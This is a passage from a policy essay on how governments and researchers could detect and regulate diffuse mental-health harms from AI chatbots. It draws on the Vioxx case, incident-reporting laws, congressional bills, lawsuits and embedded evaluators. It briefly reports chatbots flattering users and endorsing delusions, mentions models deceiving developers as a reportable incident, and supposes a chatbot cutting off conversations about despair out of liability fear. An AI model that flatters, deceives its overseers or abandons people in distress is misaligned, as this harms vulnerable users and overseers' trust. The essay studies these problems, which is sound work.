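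Braghieri and colleagues could measure Facebook's effect on students' mental health because the company opened the site to colleges in stages, starting in 2004. They combined the opening dates with a national student health survey and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. They did not need Facebook's logs or cooperation. But Facebook had not chosen the colleges at random, so the researchers had to assume that mental health would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups.

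A chatbot company would not need that assumption if it chose at random who gets a new feature first. For example, it could do this with long-term memory, which might make lonely users more attached to the chatbot.

Many users would ignore the feature, which weakens the comparison. If only a fifth of those offered it used it, and it raised their risk of a 1% condition by 10%, the risk in the whole group would rise by 2%. The company would need about 3.9 million people per group to detect that increase. It cannot solve this by comparing only those who used the feature, because people who choose to use it may differ in other ways from those who don't. A company with 100 million users has enough people, but if only 1% agreed to take part, it would have 500,000 per group. Features that reach everyone, such as a change in how much the chatbot flatters its users, are easier to test.

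Users can reasonably object to taking part in such an experiment without knowing it. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people to see whether this changed the mood of what they wrote. The effect was tiny. Facebook had relied on its general terms of use for consent. The study caused an outcry when it was published in 2014, and the journal issued an expression of concern about consent. Researchers who plan to follow people's mental health for a year in a trial should ask them first, even though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

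Random delay is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether a feature helps or harms, or when the company could not give it to everyone at once. If a company can extend a new suicide safeguard to only a tenth of its users each week, choosing the order at random deprives nobody of protection they would otherwise have had. A company would find it much harder to justify holding back a safeguard it already believes is effective, or deliberately giving vulnerable teenagers a version it suspects is harmful.

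An independent board should also watch the results and be able to stop the trial. Merck's Alzheimer's prevention trial shows the danger of not having one. Still, staged trials do not seem uniquely risky, since technology companies routinely give different users different versions of a product to see which one people use more. Asking some of those users whether they are sleeping badly or feeling hopeless would add far less risk than the new versions do.

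### The links that nobody has measured

Between using a chatbot and becoming ill because of it there are several steps, and the evidence gets thinner with each one:

| Link | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People use chatbots for emotional support | Surveys and company logs | Logs leave out non-users |
| Some users show signs of illness | OpenAI's weekly estimates | No published error rates |
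| Chatbots sometimes reply badly | Ratings by doctors and developers | Mostly tests on invented or unusually hard cases |
| Replies change what users believe or do | Short trials and signs in Claude conversations | Little follow-up |
| Users become ill more often than similar non-users | Patient records and surveys | No reliable comparison |
| Changing a chatbot changes how many become ill | No direct measurement | Nobody has linked versions to diagnoses |

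The third link has received much attention. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 doctors rated 888 chatbot answers to medical questions. They judged 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's to be unsafe. OpenAI asked clinicians to compare its models' replies to people in distress, and they found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed only 71 to 77% of the time about which replies were desirable. OpenAI also warns that error rates on its hardest tests do not represent ordinary conversations. This is another reason to doubt Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of how many conversations about self-harm are harmful, because they based it on OpenAI's ratings.

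Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed the research on mental health harms from chatbots in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. They screened 3,137 papers, kept 119 and listed 22 types of harm. SmarterArticles reports that they found the conceptual work on these harms still speculative. They concluded that it remained unclear how often chatbots produce false statements, bias and flattery, and how these affect users. The list is useful for deciding what to measure, but it is not evidence that all 22 harms are common.

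The benefits are nearly as uncertain as the harms. GAO found that the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, and it lists unproven effectiveness and the potential for harm among the main challenges. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the case reports on psychosis can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it.

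Linking logs to health records would help with the last three links. Stein and colleagues suggest that users could donate their data, so the company wouldn't have to hand over conversations without consent. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford similarly plan to compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This could show whether a patient's delusions appeared before or after the chatbot began to endorse them, which neither the Danish nor the Tennessee notes could reliably establish. Estimating how often chatbots make healthy people ill would also require logs and records from people who never became patients.

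## Who must watch for AI harms and who can order a change

Researchers can link chat logs to health records only if the users agree and the company that holds the logs cooperates. None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York clearly requires companies to cooperate. These laws require companies to report some harms to the authorities, but legislators wrote them mainly with accidents and catastrophes in mind.

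### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems with a particular use. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

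Articles 72 and 73 cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets essential services. Under Article 72, the company that provides such a system must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 73, the company must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains. It must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The normal deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

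Articles 72 and 73 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. The Act's general starting date did not change, so the two articles may already apply, but they will probably have little effect until the other high-risk rules apply too.

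California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers the handful of companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's similar RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, notes that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

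| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Would a small rise in a common illness count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Report serious incidents to the AI Office and assess systemic risks | Probably not as an incident, possibly as a systemic risk |
| EU, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor performance themselves | Only if the provider chose to measure it |
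| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | Probably not |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Report similar incidents to the state | No |

The public will see very little of this reporting. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's reports go to different authorities, with no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure of incident reports. California's office will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it won't identify the companies.

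A separate California law, SB 243, is closer to what a study of diffuse harm would need. As passed in 2025, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports start in July 2027, and the office must post the data online. But the law does not require companies to report how many people used the chatbot, so the public will not be able to calculate the rate of referrals per user from these reports. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector.

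### Would 100,000 extra cases be an incident?

In the earlier example, a chatbot with 100 million users raises their risk of some condition from 1% to 1.1% a year, causing 100,000 extra cases annually. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes a malfunction or incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm to a person's health. Each extra case could fit that definition. But the extra cases would be only about 9% of all cases among users, and nobody could tell which ones they were. The company could therefore look at any one case and honestly conclude that its chatbot probably didn't cause it.

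A regulator could try to treat the whole increase as one incident. DLA Piper reports that companies have criticized the definition as vague, which may leave room for that argument, but the reading is strained because the rule is about events. The example also assumes that Article 73 applies. A general chatbot that people use for company or advice is not on the high-risk list merely because many people use it.

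California's definition is narrower. It covers security breaches, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, but any other event counts only if a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The chatbot in the example would harm 50 people about every four and a half hours, but never in a single incident. Vioxx would not have qualified either, even on Graham's estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases.

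The EU's definition of systemic risk is more promising. It covers negative effects on public health that can spread at scale, and does not require a single event. Companies can show they comply with Article 55 by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and monitor their models after release. So the AI Office could reasonably ask a large chatbot company what it knows about its users' mental health.

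Relying on this has two problems. First, a systemic risk has to come from the advanced capabilities of the most powerful models, but an older, cheaper chatbot might make people just as lonely. Second, Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data, so a company could collect thumbs-up ratings and complaints, find no problem and say that it had monitored its model.

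The AI Office would at least have strong powers if it did find a risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2001, the FDA could not order even a label change for Vioxx. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but gives nobody the power to order a company to change a model.

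### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on advanced AI as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The bills would give the government different degrees of control. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards.

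The SAFE AI Act also includes emergency powers to halt a model. Sara Jacobs, one of its three sponsors, said in her office's press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that these powers were for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A chatbot that slightly raises the rate of depression is a serious danger but not an immediate one in the usual sense. Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, and the chatbot in the example would cause 150,000 extra cases of depression in that time.

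The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This rule suits cases where a model breaks into another company's computers, the kind of event Jacobs had in mind when she introduced the outline. It is less clear that it would help someone who became depressed after months of using a chatbot that worked as its developer intended.

Legislators have tended to define harm by the size of a single incident. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, published in July 2026 as U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), used the same threshold as California of more than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, notes that three of its four kinds of critical safety incident required no harm at all. This is a strength because near misses can reveal a danger before anyone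 is hurt. But the commentary also criticizes the bill for letting the government act only on large events.

The July version of FRONTIER gave companies 72 hours to report an incident. A separate bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give them seven days from discovering dangerous activity, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases. These deadlines are sensible for a cyberattack, but with a diffuse harm the long delay comes before discovery, and a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look for the harm.

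### Proposals for watching ordinary use

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor in 2025, proposed a reporting system modelled partly on drug safety. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could report others voluntarily. SB 53 adopted a narrow version of this system. The public can report only critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so someone whose brother became delusional while using a chatbot usually couldn't report it under that law.

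Gailmard and colleagues defend starting with a short list of severe events. They argue that broad criteria overwhelm agencies with reports of minor events, and that the list can grow as the agency gains experience. Where possible, they would also send reports to agencies that already have power over the product, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA. This design seems right for sudden failures. But they acknowledge that reports are little help in estimating the size of a risk without figures on how much people use the product. The FDA had this problem with its 26 reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx.

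Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect those figures. An agency could ask companies for the number of users and the amount of use by region, industry and purpose, then compare the answers with surveys and other data on people's lives. Voluntary requests are more flexible than legal demands, but Stein and colleagues warn that the companies that answer may not be typical. A government with the legal power can compel answers. In Britain, for example, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply data.

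For detecting diffuse harms, having a statistics office collect chatbot usage figures from companies is a better starting point than incident reports. A statistics office has no product to defend and already knows how to handle confidential data from competing companies. It could add questions about chatbots to a national health survey and use the companies' figures to check whether people's answers were plausible. Regional totals alone would be much weaker evidence, because places where people use chatbots heavily differ from other places in many other ways. The office could not order a change itself, so it would need to pass its findings to a regulator that could.

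Funding could be an obstacle. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. The SAFE AI Act would give major new duties to the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A health survey costs little compared with testing advanced models, but an understaffed agency will probably look first for dangers that could kill many people at once.

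### Are AI developers in the same position as Merck?

Like Merck, AI developers earn more when more people use their products, and they are usually the first to judge whether those products cause harm. They also control more of the evidence than Merck did. Researchers in Tennessee and California could study Vioxx without Merck's permission because insurers had their own records of who took it. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable record of who uses ChatGPT, how much and for what purpose.

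Developers also try to influence the rules, as Merck influenced the wording of its label. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the draft would have limited government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. A diffuse harm would almost certainly not qualify. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft put the company's business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety.

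That is a critic's interpretation, and a company can sincerely believe that a government with broad powers over AI would misuse them. But sincerity does not make a company a good judge of its own product. Merck's scientists were probably sincere too when they attributed the VIGOR results to naproxen.

In some cases, AI developers have been more open than Merck was about unflattering findings. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and Anthropic published evidence that users tend to approve of conversations that could distort their beliefs. After the VIGOR trial, Merck gave its sales representatives a pamphlet that omitted the trial.

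An AI developer will also usually have less to lose than a drug maker by admitting a problem, because correcting a chatbot is much cheaper than withdrawing a drug. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days and kept its customers. Merck had no earlier version of Vioxx to go back to, and withdrawing the drug meant giving up $2.5 billion a year in sales.

The exception is a harm caused by the same feature that keeps people coming back. If long, affectionate conversations make some users lonelier and also keep them subscribed, fixing the problem will cost the developer money, and its incentives will be much more like Merck's. Concern for its reputation may not outweigh that financial incentive, because a 10% increase in depression makes no headlines until somebody has measured it, whereas a shocking transcript can embarrass a company within hours.

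### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The attorneys general allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for younger users and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

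These are allegations, and none of them shows how often ChatGPT harms people. The suits could still produce important evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Lawsuits against Merck produced the memo about the three missing heart attacks, the April 2001 analysis of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials and data from unpublished trials. The suits against OpenAI might produce an internal study comparing heavy users with light ones, or messages about why the company kept or removed a feature.

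State lawsuits also work better than private ones against diffuse harms. A user who sues over such a harm has the same difficulty proving its cause as the people who sued Merck had. An attorney general who accuses a company of misleading the public generally has to prove that its safety claims were deceptive, but not which users became ill. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make private suits against AI developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, but easier procedures alone would not solve the problem of proving who was harmed.

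But lawsuits are slow, and most of the Merck documents became public after Vioxx had left the market. The parties may also settle and keep the evidence secret, unless the states insist on disclosure, as they did in 1998 when they made the American tobacco companies publish millions of internal documents. And the threat of a lawsuit may persuade a company's lawyers that it is safer not to study a possible harm.

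### Examiners inside the companies

An outsider with access to a company's staff and files could find such a study much earlier. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

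In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the organizations to delay publication.

Under an arrangement like this, an examiner who read Merck's April 2001 analysis of deaths could have asked why the company's later report to the FDA gave different figures. Just knowing that an examiner could ask might have changed what Merck sent.

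But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the power of METR and the others, who are there by agreement and can only publish what they find. Bank examiners work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices. The value of the published findings also depends on how the companies use their power to redact. Removing a security detail is reasonable, but removing the number of users in distress because it is commercially sensitive would hide the evidence of harm that the findings are meant to provide.

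These evaluators are also unlikely to look for diffuse harms to users. METR is best known for testing whether models could carry out long or dangerous tasks on their own, and Apollo Research for studying whether they deceive people. Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to understand how models behave and why. They might be able to explain why an update made a chatbot more flattering, but it would take epidemiologists to count how many users became depressed afterwards.

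Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Requiring at least one auditor at each company to examine the company's research on users' health, including unpublished studies, would address one of the worst problems in the Vioxx case at little cost.

### What monitoring could cost

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a government database of those conversations would be dangerous even if it were meant to protect the people in it. Stein and colleagues suggest using anonymized data or asking people to donate their logs. Most of the figures in their proposal are totals, which can be collected without anyone reading a conversation. Linking individual users to health records is much more intrusive, and researchers should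 do it only with consent.

False alarms are another drawback. Suppose OpenAI had to report every user who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. Its October 2025 estimate implies 1.2 million reports a week, or about 62 million a year. The databases that the FDA recently merged received about 6 million reports a year for all the products they covered. Nobody could investigate 62 million, and many would concern people whom the chatbot had helped or not affected. This is a good argument against reporting common signs case by case, but a weak one against publishing a monthly total with the detector's error rates.

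Small companies would find monitoring harder to afford, which is one reason the state laws cover only developers of very large models. But a model's size is a poor guide to how many people it might make ill. SB 53 does not cover a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model. If such an app had a million users and doubled their risk of a condition that 1% of them would otherwise develop each year, it would cause 10,000 extra cases a year. The large chatbot in the example has 100 times as many users but would cause 10 times as many extra cases.

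A fairer rule would depend on the number of users and the purpose of the product. Stein and colleagues point to the EU's rules for online platforms, some of which apply only to platforms with more than 45 million European users. The threshold should be far lower for a companion app aimed at teenagers. Companies below the threshold could report only how many people use their product and for how long, which they almost certainly already know.

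Companies also worry about revealing commercial information to competitors, such as figures on use by industry that could show a rival where to find customers. Stein and colleagues accept this concern but think some publicity could encourage useful competition. They also warn that when governments have promised complete confidentiality in other industries, commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety. Delaying publication by a few months would protect most business plans without hiding a harm for years.

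Strict rules could also take away something that helps people. A company that fears being blamed for suicides might make its chatbot end any conversation about despair, which would protect the company but could leave some people with nobody to talk to. In the Therabot trial, a carefully supervised chatbot seemed to reduce symptoms of depression. Regulators should therefore require much less evidence to order a company to measure a possible harm than to make it withdraw a product. The FDA now has roughly this range of powers over drugs, from requiring a study to changing a label to ending sales.

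Finally, the company that looks hardest for harms can suffer for disclosing them. OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts led to an entry in the AI Incident Database that a language model counted as thousands of harms. A rival that had never checked its logs would have added nothing to the total. Gailmard and colleagues recommend protecting companies from penalties if they report a problem promptly and were not wilfully negligent. American aviation has a similar arrangement for pilots, who can report their own mistakes confidentially and usually avoid licence suspension.

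Such protection can go too far. If reporting a harm gave a company immunity from lawsuits, Merck could have sent the FDA its unfavourable data and withheld the internal documents about how it handled them. Drug law protects companies less broadly, by not treating a company's report to the FDA as an admission that its drug caused the harm. AI law could copy that rule and also require every large chatbot company to publish the same measurements, so that a company would no longer look worse than its competitors just because it had checked for harms.
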